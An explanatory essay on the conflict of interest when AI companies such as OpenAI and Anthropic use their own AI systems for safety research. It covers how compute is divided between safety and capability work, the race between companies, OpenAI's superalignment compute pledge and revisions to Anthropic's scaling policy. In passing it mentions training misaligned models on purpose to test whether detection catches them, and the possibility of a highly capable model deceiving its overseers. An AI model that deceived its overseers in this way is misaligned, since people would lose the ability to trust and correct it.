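# Conflict of interest when a for-profit AI company uses its own AI systems for safety research

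## What the conflict of interest is

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from systems that are more capable or cheaper than earlier ones. They also say that such systems could become dangerous, and they pay for research to keep them safe. AI systems now do a growing part of that research. This creates a conflict of interest because the same systems can also help build more capable successors, from which the company profits. The company decides whether the systems work on safety or on their successors, judges the results and chooses what to publish.

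An AI researcher is an AI system that does research, such as proposing ideas, running experiments and writing up results. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to work faster or more cheaply. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm. It includes testing, monitoring and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend). Both need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and access to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached so far.

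### The plan and where it came from

Automated alignment research is alignment research done largely by AI systems. The plan is for a company to build an AI system that is good enough at research to be useful and well enough aligned for people to rely on it. The company then has many copies of that system work on how to align a somewhat more capable one. It uses the findings to train the more capable system, which takes over the research, and the cycle repeats.

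In March 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an "alignment MVP" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. MVP stands for minimal viable product, the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike reasoned that people might never find a permanent solution to alignment on their own, but might manage to build a system that could help them look for one. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation make progress by spending money on compute. He also found it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one. If that holds in general, people could pick the best of a hundred machine-made proposals, or of a million, so the plan depends heavily on whoever does the picking.

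OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and pledged it a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by then. The team was to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Existing methods relied on people supervising the model, and OpenAI expected that people would not be able to supervise such systems. It therefore planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute. To make sure this system was aligned, the team would use other AI systems to help evaluate work too difficult for people to judge, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

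Leike described the working arrangement that summer in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He expected AI to take over one type of task after another rather than replace employees one by one. The gains would come late, because the same staff can support about a hundred times as much research once people have to do only one task in a hundred. He expected the first such system to find out how to align the next version of itself, not to solve superintelligence.

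Since then the goal has widened. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes an automated *AI* researcher, due by March 2028, that would advance "deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), lists building this system and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's top priorities. He expects the work to lead towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear this process, while some people hope it will lead to a breakthrough in alignment.

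Anthropic, where Leike now works, is pursuing something similar. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment in which copies of its model Claude worked on one well-defined alignment problem. By August, Anthropic thought that automating the alignment stage of training could soon become practical. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, Anthropic's systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI research teams.

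In OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves) already work more hours than people do. By mid-August 2026 they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June the human total was larger. By November the agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to a summary by AP (2026). However, Anthropic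 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Running time is also a poor measure of achievement. The agents mostly carry out plans that people make, and high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

### Why the same system can do both kinds of research

Days after OpenAI's 2023 announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) praised the commitment as real and meaningful but objected to the plan's central step. A human-level alignment researcher, he wrote, is "also a human-level AI capabilities researcher". Alignment draws on general skills and knowledge, so nobody can build a machine that is good only at alignment. Mowshowitz worried that the project was "capabilities in disguise, whether or not there is any intent for that to happen".

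Safety research and commercial development involve much of the same daily work. A human researcher testing whether a new training method makes a model more honest writes code, starts training runs, looks for bugs and compares the results with earlier ones, and so does a colleague trying to make the model better at selling insurance.

Leike had conceded much of this in 2022, a year before Mowshowitz wrote. He noted that people doing experimental alignment work spend most of their time on things any machine-learning researcher does, so a system similar to his alignment MVP could plausibly speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. He did not think this ruled out the plan, because he expected machine-learning research to be automated anyway once models were capable enough, and an alignment MVP would then make no difference to the overall pace.

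In the interview with Filan, he divided the tasks into two kinds. Implementing and running experiments was ordinary machine-learning work, which the industry would automate anyway. His team's job was to automate the tasks particular to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve human oversight, or what to do next when experts disagree about the whole direction. He also addressed the worry that a system able to do alignment research could simply improve itself. He said that large training runs take months, during which the system is available for alignment research, and that it was unclear how many easy efficiency gains were left. He added that the alignment community was so much smaller than the capability community that alignment would gain more if automation benefited both equally.

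The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is evidence against the hope that the easy gains had run out. Leike's argument from size depends on what "equally" means. A hypothetical company might have 20 human researchers on safety and 200 on capability, then acquire AI researchers able to do the work of 2,000 people. If it gives half of this capacity to each side, safety has the equivalent of 1,020 people against 1,200. If it divides the capacity in proportion to the existing staff, safety gets the equivalent of about 182 more people. Both sides then move roughly ten times as fast, and safety is still outnumbered ten to one. Leike's argument holds in the first case but not the second, and the company's management chooses between them.

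By 2026 OpenAI was citing the overlap between safety and capability research as a reason to build an automated AI researcher, which it writes "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Mowshowitz had raised the same overlap as an objection. Pachocki describes the company's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This alignment technique was also key to training the early AI assistants. The capability gain that a piece of safety research produces in this way is its spillover. Spillover is no sign of bad research or bad faith, but it means that an outsider can learn little from a project's label about who benefits from the work.

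Anthropic observes that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems, with no single score to show whether an answer is right. Pachocki says that current training methods improve easy-to-measure skills faster than skills that are hard to quantify. Together, these observations suggest that AI systems will tend to be better at capability research than at the most important parts of alignment research. A manager who gave them the tasks they did best would drift towards capability research without deciding to.

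### What research ethics means by the term

People in medicine have argued about conflicts of interest for decades because doctors and scientists take money from companies whose products they test and prescribe. The standard account goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson's 1993 article *Understanding financial conflicts of interest*. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, built on it in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary one.

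A medical researcher's primary interests include the welfare of patients and the integrity of the research. Secondary interests include money, promotion and fame. Most secondary interests are legitimate within limits, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules focus on money because it is easier to count than the others, and the committee did not think it was necessarily more corrupting.

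In an AI company, the primary interest is safety and the main secondary interest is profit. Businesses take no equivalent of a doctor's oath to rank them this way, but AI companies have done so themselves, at least in words. Pachocki writes that the scaling of AI systems "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", and OpenAI says it will slow or stop development when the risk is unacceptable. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin objects in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the term had a clear meaning in law and public policy long before Thompson and the Institute of Medicine defined it. Lawyers usually start from a duty that one party owes another, such as a trustee's duty to a beneficiary. Whether an AI company owes the public such a duty is hard to determine, and the answer differs between companies. The research-ethics definition is easier to apply because it requires only that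 the circumstances put judgement at risk.

A conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone, so identifying one accuses nobody. It is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". The influence may also be unconscious, and the US Office of Research Integrity likewise describes researchers who let other interests take precedence "knowingly or unknowingly". An AI company's safety team can therefore have a conflict of interest even if every member is sincere.

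The National Academies committee considered two common replies from people told that they have a conflict of interest: that money would never sway them, and that others should judge their results and ignore their finances. It found that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that the motives behind an institution's decisions are usually harder to discern than a person's. Many of the people affected by a decision also cannot judge it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are close calls, with respectable reasons on each side. These points apply with some force to a company deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to use.

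The committee distinguishes a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which both competing aims have a claim to come first. AI companies can often describe their situation as a conflict of obligation. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's dangerous AI. If he is right, some capability research serves safety, and a company that moves AI researchers to it may be making an honest choice between two duties. But that choice is also the profitable one, so the argument doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Pachocki himself warns against letting the argument become "an excuse for recklessness".

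### Three decisions

OpenAI says that people still choose what the company researches, weigh the ideas and results that come in, and decide when to scale up a system, hold it back or release it. Those people work for the company, and the conflict of interest can do harm through their decisions.

The first decision is what the AI systems work on. This can be measured by the safety share, the fraction of a company's compute or AI labour that goes to safety research, but the figure is meaningful only if the company also states the denominator. A manager who wants to move human researchers from safety to capability work has to persuade people who chose their field and can resign, whereas AI systems can be reassigned with a new instruction. Everyone outside the company and most people inside it could fail to notice the change.

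Someone must also judge whether the results are good enough. In capability research, a wrong answer tends to show up as a model that performs no better, but in safety research it can look like success, because a test that finds nothing wrong may be a bad test. Anthropic expects that evaluating ideas, rather than generating them, could become the main bottleneck once AI systems produce research ideas in bulk. Leike's plan assumed that people would recognise good alignment work, with help from trusted AI if necessary. In practice, the people judging that work are employed by a company that would like to proceed and can do so if they approve the results.

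The company must also decide which findings to publish and which to act on. It may include them in a risk report, its published assessment of its safeguards and the dangers its models pose, or it may keep them private. Mowshowitz took OpenAI's 2023 promise to share its alignment results as a strong indication that the work was not meant for profit. He added that sharing could also speed up AI development if the methods turned out to have commercial uses, and that it would be difficult to know what to hold back. A company may therefore withhold findings out of caution or because it benefits from doing so, and outsiders can't tell which. Acting on a finding is even harder when it concerns a model the company already uses internally, often before any public release. If the company is using that model to help build its successor, acting on the finding means interrupting the work from which it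 expects its next profits.

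## What a company gains by moving its AI researchers to capability work

A company that puts more of its AI researchers on capability work gets its next model sooner, or gets one that costs less to run. Either result helps it win customers and stay ahead of rivals. The size of the gain depends on how much extra labour and compute advance research, which outsiders can only estimate.

A rough calculation suggests that an AI company with a small safety programme has a stronger incentive to keep it small than to close it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of compute, so a company needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic put safety work at about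 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development in one week of July. If all the rest went to capability research, moving the safety compute there too would have sped up capability research by about 3 per cent, bringing a year's progress forward by eleven days. Raising the safety share to 30 per cent would instead have slowed capability research by about 14 per cent, and a year's progress would have taken two months longer.

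A company gains little by moving resources from its existing safety research to capability work, but it gives up a good deal of capability work if it expands safety research several times over. The temptation to favor capability work is strongest when AI researchers multiply the company's research capacity and someone has to decide how to divide the increase. Safety can then stay at its usual small share without anyone cancelling a project or breaking up a team.

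In the registration statement for its stock-market listing, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it divides between paying customers, internal needs, and studying and building models. It adds that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. Gan infers that Anthropic sells less compute than its customers would buy, and therefore values a unit of compute in research above the revenue that unit would earn. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals. The inference covers all research, including safety, so it doesn't show that Anthropic undervalues safety. But a company that leaves paying demand unmet to protect its research will notice when capability work loses compute.

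### Dickens's argument

In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (April 2025), the writer Michael Dickens questioned the plan to automate alignment research, which he called "alignment bootstrapping". The plan relies on AI that can do research but can't yet threaten humanity's existence. Dickens found versions of it at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and in the writings of several safety researchers. He thought the plan could fail even if a company carried it out well, but he mainly questioned whether any company would carry it out at all.

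AI companies already employ many human researchers but assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. Dickens argued that if it made sense to put most human-level AI systems on alignment, it would also make sense to put most of the people there. Since companies haven't done so, he expected them to assign AI systems in the same way, with nearly all of them accelerating capability research and a small minority working on safety.

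Competition gives companies a reason to keep their AI researchers on capability work. Dickens expected that the first company to build human-level AI would be at most a few months ahead of the next. The leader would then say that it can't spare its AI for alignment because it has to stay ahead. It could say the same after each new model, until the AI is dangerous enough to kill everyone.

Dickens was skeptical of the reply that today's systems are far from dangerous and that companies will change course when the danger is close. He said he would find this easier to believe if companies were not already behaving recklessly, and that a company that means to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now. He allowed that a perfectly altruistic company might push capability first and switch at the critical moment, but he saw little reason to think any real company would.

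The comparison with human staff is weaker than it looks, because a small safety staff may partly reflect whom the company could hire. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and a company can't quickly turn a specialist in chip efficiency into one. Scarcity doesn't excuse a low share of AI researchers on safety, since a company can assign the same system to either kind of work. If scarcity explains the low share, safety's part of the work should grow as AI takes over more of it, whereas if Dickens is right, it should stay about the same. Anthropic's 6 per cent isn't enough to tell yet, since AI-driven research used only about 12 per cent of the same compute that week, EconoTimes reports. But if AI can do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, as Anthropic thinks plausible, a company that meant to switch in time would have to start soon.

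### Whether a constant share would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the plan might not require companies to change how they divide their resources. A company that spends 5 per cent on alignment today might, for example, still spend 5 per cent once it has human-level AI. Alignment becomes harder and more important as systems grow more capable, but the labour available for it also becomes more powerful, so a constant share might let alignment keep pace. Greenblatt didn't claim that it would, since that depends on how hard alignment is compared with advancing capability. He thought more resources would always improve the odds.

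He gave reasons to think that extra labour would help alignment more than capability research. Researchers might find a solution to alignment that keeps working for ever more capable systems, whereas capability research looks like an endless series of better algorithms. He also thought that safety research was shorter of labour than of compute, and that people can do much of it as theory, without running experiments. Josh You, of the research group Epoch AI, similarly suggested that a shortage of compute may hold back capability research more, so a large increase in AI labour would speed it up less.

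These claims are easier to test with numbers. Suppose AI raises research labour 20-fold in both fields, so that the safety share of labour stays the same. Suppose also that output rises as labour to the power 0.4 in capability research and to the power 0.7 in safety research. An exponent below 1 means that each additional researcher contributes less than the one before, for instance because they all queue for the same chips. The gains are then:

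- capability research: 20^0.4 ≈ 3.3 times the output
- safety research: 20^0.7 ≈ 8.1 times the output

Suppose that a dangerous system is ten years away at the old pace of capability research but arrives in three. In those three years, safety researchers complete work that would have taken about 25 years at their old pace, so AI labour has greatly improved safety's position. The company could cut the share of its labour that goes to safety from 5 per cent to about 1.4 per cent, and safety research would still speed up at least as much as capability research. A manager who believes these figures therefore has an argument for cutting the share.

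The advantage disappears if the two exponents are equal. At 0.4 both fields speed up 3.3 times, and at 0.7 both speed up 8.1 times. In either case the dangerous system arrives sooner, but safety research still completes ten years' worth of work before then, the same amount as without AI researchers. With equal exponents, any cut in the safety share leaves safety further behind.

The two exponents may well be close, because alignment experiments need compute too. Testing an oversight method on a frontier model requires running that model many times, and studying misalignment can require training misaligned models. AI researchers also run on the same chips as the experiments, so a company that is short of compute can't add AI labour to safety research without taking compute from other work, even when the research is pure theory.

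The evidence is mixed on how much AI researchers can achieve without large amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 took about 31 million hours on more powerful chips. Better algorithms made up for much of the difference, which suggests that clever researchers can achieve a lot with little compute. However, DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale, and researchers who can't run large experiments may never discover that such ideas are useful.

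Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Davidson, who studies how far AI could improve itself without extra chips, agrees that this dependence on scale slows such improvement. He thinks the effect is probably small, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

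Greenblatt's argument is strongest for theoretical safety research, which needs little compute. But theoretical work seldom has a clear measure of success, so AI researchers are likely to be better at experiments, which use compute in safety research much as they do in capability research. For the safety work that companies can automate first, assuming equal exponents therefore seems more cautious. Greenblatt thought that pausing capability research for even a few years once AI reached roughly human level, while people concentrated on safety, would improve the situation massively, but he thought such a pause was unlikely.

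### What a close rival costs

In Dickens's scenario, the leading company refuses to slow down because a rival is a few months behind. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and both companies have been moving at the same pace. The leader then halves its capability compute, and the rival changes nothing. Under the square-root assumption, the leader slows to about 71 per cent of its old pace, because the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71. It loses about 0.29 of a month of its lead each month, so the rival catches up after about ten months. With smaller cuts, the lead would shrink much more slowly.

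| Cut in the leader's capability compute | Leader's new pace, compared with its old one | Months until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 95 per cent | 58 |
| 25 per cent | 87 per cent | 22 |
| 50 per cent | 71 per cent | 10 |
| 75 per cent | 50 per cent | 6 |

The assumption that research pace rises with the square root of compute has not been confirmed with data from inside the companies. If pace rose in direct proportion to compute, a leader that halved its compute would lose its lead in six months. If pace rose only as compute to the power 0.3, the lead would last about sixteen months. If both companies' compute doubled every six months, the lead in the square-root case would last under nine months instead of ten, because the rival would do more research each month than the month before.

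If the leading company divided its research compute as Anthropic did in July, moving half of its capability compute to safety would give safety research almost nine times as much. If the speed of safety research also grows with the square root of compute, it would run about three times as fast and complete roughly thirty months' work at the old pace in ten months. The company would give up a three-month lead and gain about twenty months of extra safety research. Having a close rival means the company gives up more by making the shift, but the shift is still possible, so an executive who says "we can't" usually means that the company prefers to keep its lead.

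Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two motives for hurrying. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the commercial prize. It also bears only part of the risk that its speed adds, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' businesses along with its own. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research.

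When full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. When the chance is 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent. These figures assume the contest is removed before the other motive. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the first case and 44 per cent in the second.

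In Gan's model, companies that understand the risk still hurry because of the prize, so ignorance of the danger need not be the cause of a race. When one company slows down alone, its rivals only partly match the slowdown. The model doesn't prove that companies do race, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research, and took the risk figures from a forecasting group's worked example.

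Anthropic has come close to saying that how it divides its compute depends on its competitors. It included its compute figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and wrote that "we would expect these numbers to shift" if developers coordinated on slowing down. This supports Dickens's prediction. Without coordination, competition remains a reason to keep the current division.

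### Customers, accidents and staff

Some commercial incentives favour safety, because customers want systems they can rely on. A firm that lets an AI agent handle its accounts, for example, needs the agent to follow instructions, keep data private and stop when told to. A company that trains its models to behave this way is doing alignment research while improving its product, so it would pay for much of the work even if it cared only about sales.

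Customers can reward only what they can observe or test. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons misuse were off for 11 months for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Customers could not have seen this lapse, so they were in no position to complain or switch to a competitor before Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report. The company deserves some credit for that disclosure.

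Customers have even less reason to pay for research on systems that don't exist yet. If one company has studied whether a model much smarter than its overseers would deceive them, and another has not, their current products may still behave identically. The research could eventually prove to be the first company's most valuable, but for now it is an expense.

The risk of lawsuits, repairs and lost contracts gives a company good reason to prevent ordinary failures in its products. This incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $50 trillion of damage would bear at most a fiftieth of the cost. Delay also weakens the incentive. A manager who moves AI researchers to capability work gets a better model within months, while an accident that the missing safety research would have prevented may come years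 later, possibly at another company. Fear of accidents therefore gives a company more reason to make its current products safe than to research the safety of later, more dangerous systems.

Employees are better placed than customers to push for that research, because some of them know what the company is working on and what it has put off. Many of them evidently care about it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A company that depends on such people has a commercial reason to keep them satisfied, which may mean doing research that has no customers.

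The signatories turned to a government, however, which suggests that many of them doubt their employers could slow down alone. Their bargaining power also comes from being hard to replace. As AI takes over more of the research, a company loses less when a human researcher resigns in protest. This incentive is therefore likely to weaken just as the division of AI labour starts to matter most. Employees who own shares also have a financial interest in the next model.

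### The "Race to the Top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that competition can be made to favour safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few do, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He reports a similar effect at times among customers and in the media. Published safety techniques can also spread, since any company can adopt them.

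Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, a danger he calls "very real". He claims that the opposite force is strong and that people underestimate it because it works quietly. He also says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the company has sometimes accepted the losses shown in the table above. But the evidence for the wider effect is mostly Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in it being true.

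The Race to the Top depends on outsiders learning about a company's practices. A job candidate can mention a published safety policy or a well-known research team to a competing employer, but is much less likely to know what fraction of a company's AI researchers worked on alignment last month, or whether that fraction is falling. The Race to the Top can therefore reward research on later systems that the company publishes and recruits admire. It offers little reward for research that stays private, and it doesn't penalize a company for quietly never starting a project.

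Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This is a serious problem for anyone judging how a company uses its AI researchers. If leading is a means to safety, then putting more AI researchers on capability work can count as a contribution to safety, and the profitable decision again looks like the responsible one. The argument also gives no standard for how large a lead is enough.

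David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, rejects the whole approach in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the harms worse, but says that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He points out that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf's "cannot" goes too far, since a practice that attracts good recruits serves both interests. His objection is stronger when the two interests diverge, as when safety research has no audience and delays the next model.

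Investors may not always object to restraint. According to Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading when it announced in November that it was delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a delay that made the company lose its lead. The delay was public, so recruits, customers and competitors could all respond to it.

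A company could publish its division of labour in the same way. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and have an independent auditor verify the figures. They argue that competitors and the public could then trust a company that says it is slowing down, and that this might start a "race to the top" as evidence of danger grows. Job candidates could compare employers by the share of compute that goes to safety research, including research on systems that no customer has used.

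## Reading a company's promise to put resources into safety

Until companies publish audited figures of that kind, outsiders have to rely largely on promises. A company can make a promise sincerely and still commit itself to very little. Five questions help to show how much a promise is worth:

- Share of what? A percentage needs a denominator, and the company also has to say which work counts as safety research.
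- Over what period? A company with four years to deliver can leave most of the expense to the fourth.
- Counted by whom? A company that does its own counting can choose the method after it has seen the result.
- Revocable by whom? If the chief executive can withdraw the promise alone, it is only a statement of current plans.
- What happens if the company breaks it? The answer may be a fine, some embarrassment or nothing at all.

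### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge is a good test because it named both a figure and a period. The company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The percentage applied only to compute secured by that July, so the promised amount stayed fixed while the company's total kept growing. Assuming the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it is about 39 times as large after four years (2.5^4 ≈ 39), and the promised compute is then about 0.5 per cent of it (0.2 ÷ 39).

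| Date | OpenAI's total compute, if July 2023 = 1 | A fifth of the 2023 stock, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1 | 20 per cent |
| July 2024 | 2.5 | 8 per cent |
| July 2025 | 6.3 | 3.2 per cent |
| July 2026 | 15.6 | 1.3 per cent |
| July 2027 | 39.1 | 0.5 per cent |

If compute doubled each year, the final share would be 1.25 per cent, and if it tripled, about 0.25 per cent. The table also assumes that alignment research keeps a fifth of the 2023 stock for all four years, which is a generous reading of the promise. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team, OpenAI never explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. At 5 per cent a year, the share in July 2027 would be about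 0.13 per cent.

It was also unclear which work counted toward the pledge. OpenAI committed the compute to aligning superintelligence and called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but it expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling methods up to deployment. It said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. However, the two overlap, and OpenAI gave no rule for dividing the compute between them.

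Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its allocation never came close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, but one source said that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

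Five sources said getting compute became harder after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then had to take him back. Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. On either account, the public promise gave the team little help in the quarterly budget.

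In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its "core priorities" for quite some time, as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

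OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment on the missing compute, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, said that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and called for "harmony of safety and capabilities". As Kahn describes it, they emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work to make later, more powerful models safe. The 2023 pledge was for research on those later models, and customers have little reason to pay for that research.

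This evidence shows that the team went without the compute, but it doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Kahn's sources were anonymous and spoke about only one team, while the pledge covered many. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver all the promised compute at the end. According to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1 to 2 per cent of compute, but the summary doesn't give the total used to calculate that percentage. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing its own count.

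Departing employees were the people best placed to report a breach, but they had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. But some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity.

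Google DeepMind does not appear to have made a comparable public pledge of a fixed share of its compute. This does not count in its favour, because outsiders cannot show that a company missed a target it never set.

### How Anthropic rewrote its main commitment

Anthropic promised to make its progress depend on safety work, rather than to set aside a specific share of compute for it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, links the capabilities of its models to the safeguards they need. When Anthropic revised the policy a year later, it kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024). Under such a policy, a company in a hurry would have to put enough resources into safeguards or wait.

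Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that the company "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

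The employee who led the rewrite explained it more fully in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Many people still believed that Anthropic had bound itself to stop, and the employee accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

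The post also gives evidence that a revocable promise can move resources. Researchers prioritized filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons largely because the policy required them. The employee believes Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse. But the policy may have diverted effort from more useful work. Security staff focused on a few measures against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and may have neglected many smaller weaknesses. The employee concluded that rigid commitments are harder to get right than they had seemed.

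The next requirements would have been much more burdensome. People at Anthropic generally took the old policy to mean that more capable models would need protection against state-backed attackers. The employee saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing development, "potentially for years", or doing something with a similar effect. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. The employee thought that Anthropic should not slow down this much on its own, and describes the rewrite as correcting design flaws. That explanation may well be sincere, but Anthropic still gave up the promise shortly before keeping it was likely to require a major sacrifice.

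Anthropic's published version history shows that two smaller revisions had also eased requirements at convenient moments. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy allowed six months. In May 2025, the month it brought its third level of safeguards into force, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that security at that level had to withstand. Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed tests, and both changes may have been sensible. Anyone reading such a policy should still compare the date a company loosened a rule with the date the rule would have begun to constrain it.

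Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying development under certain conditions. The first is that Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed until it can. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The condition may never apply, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. Anthropic also promises to delay if all competitors with models at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

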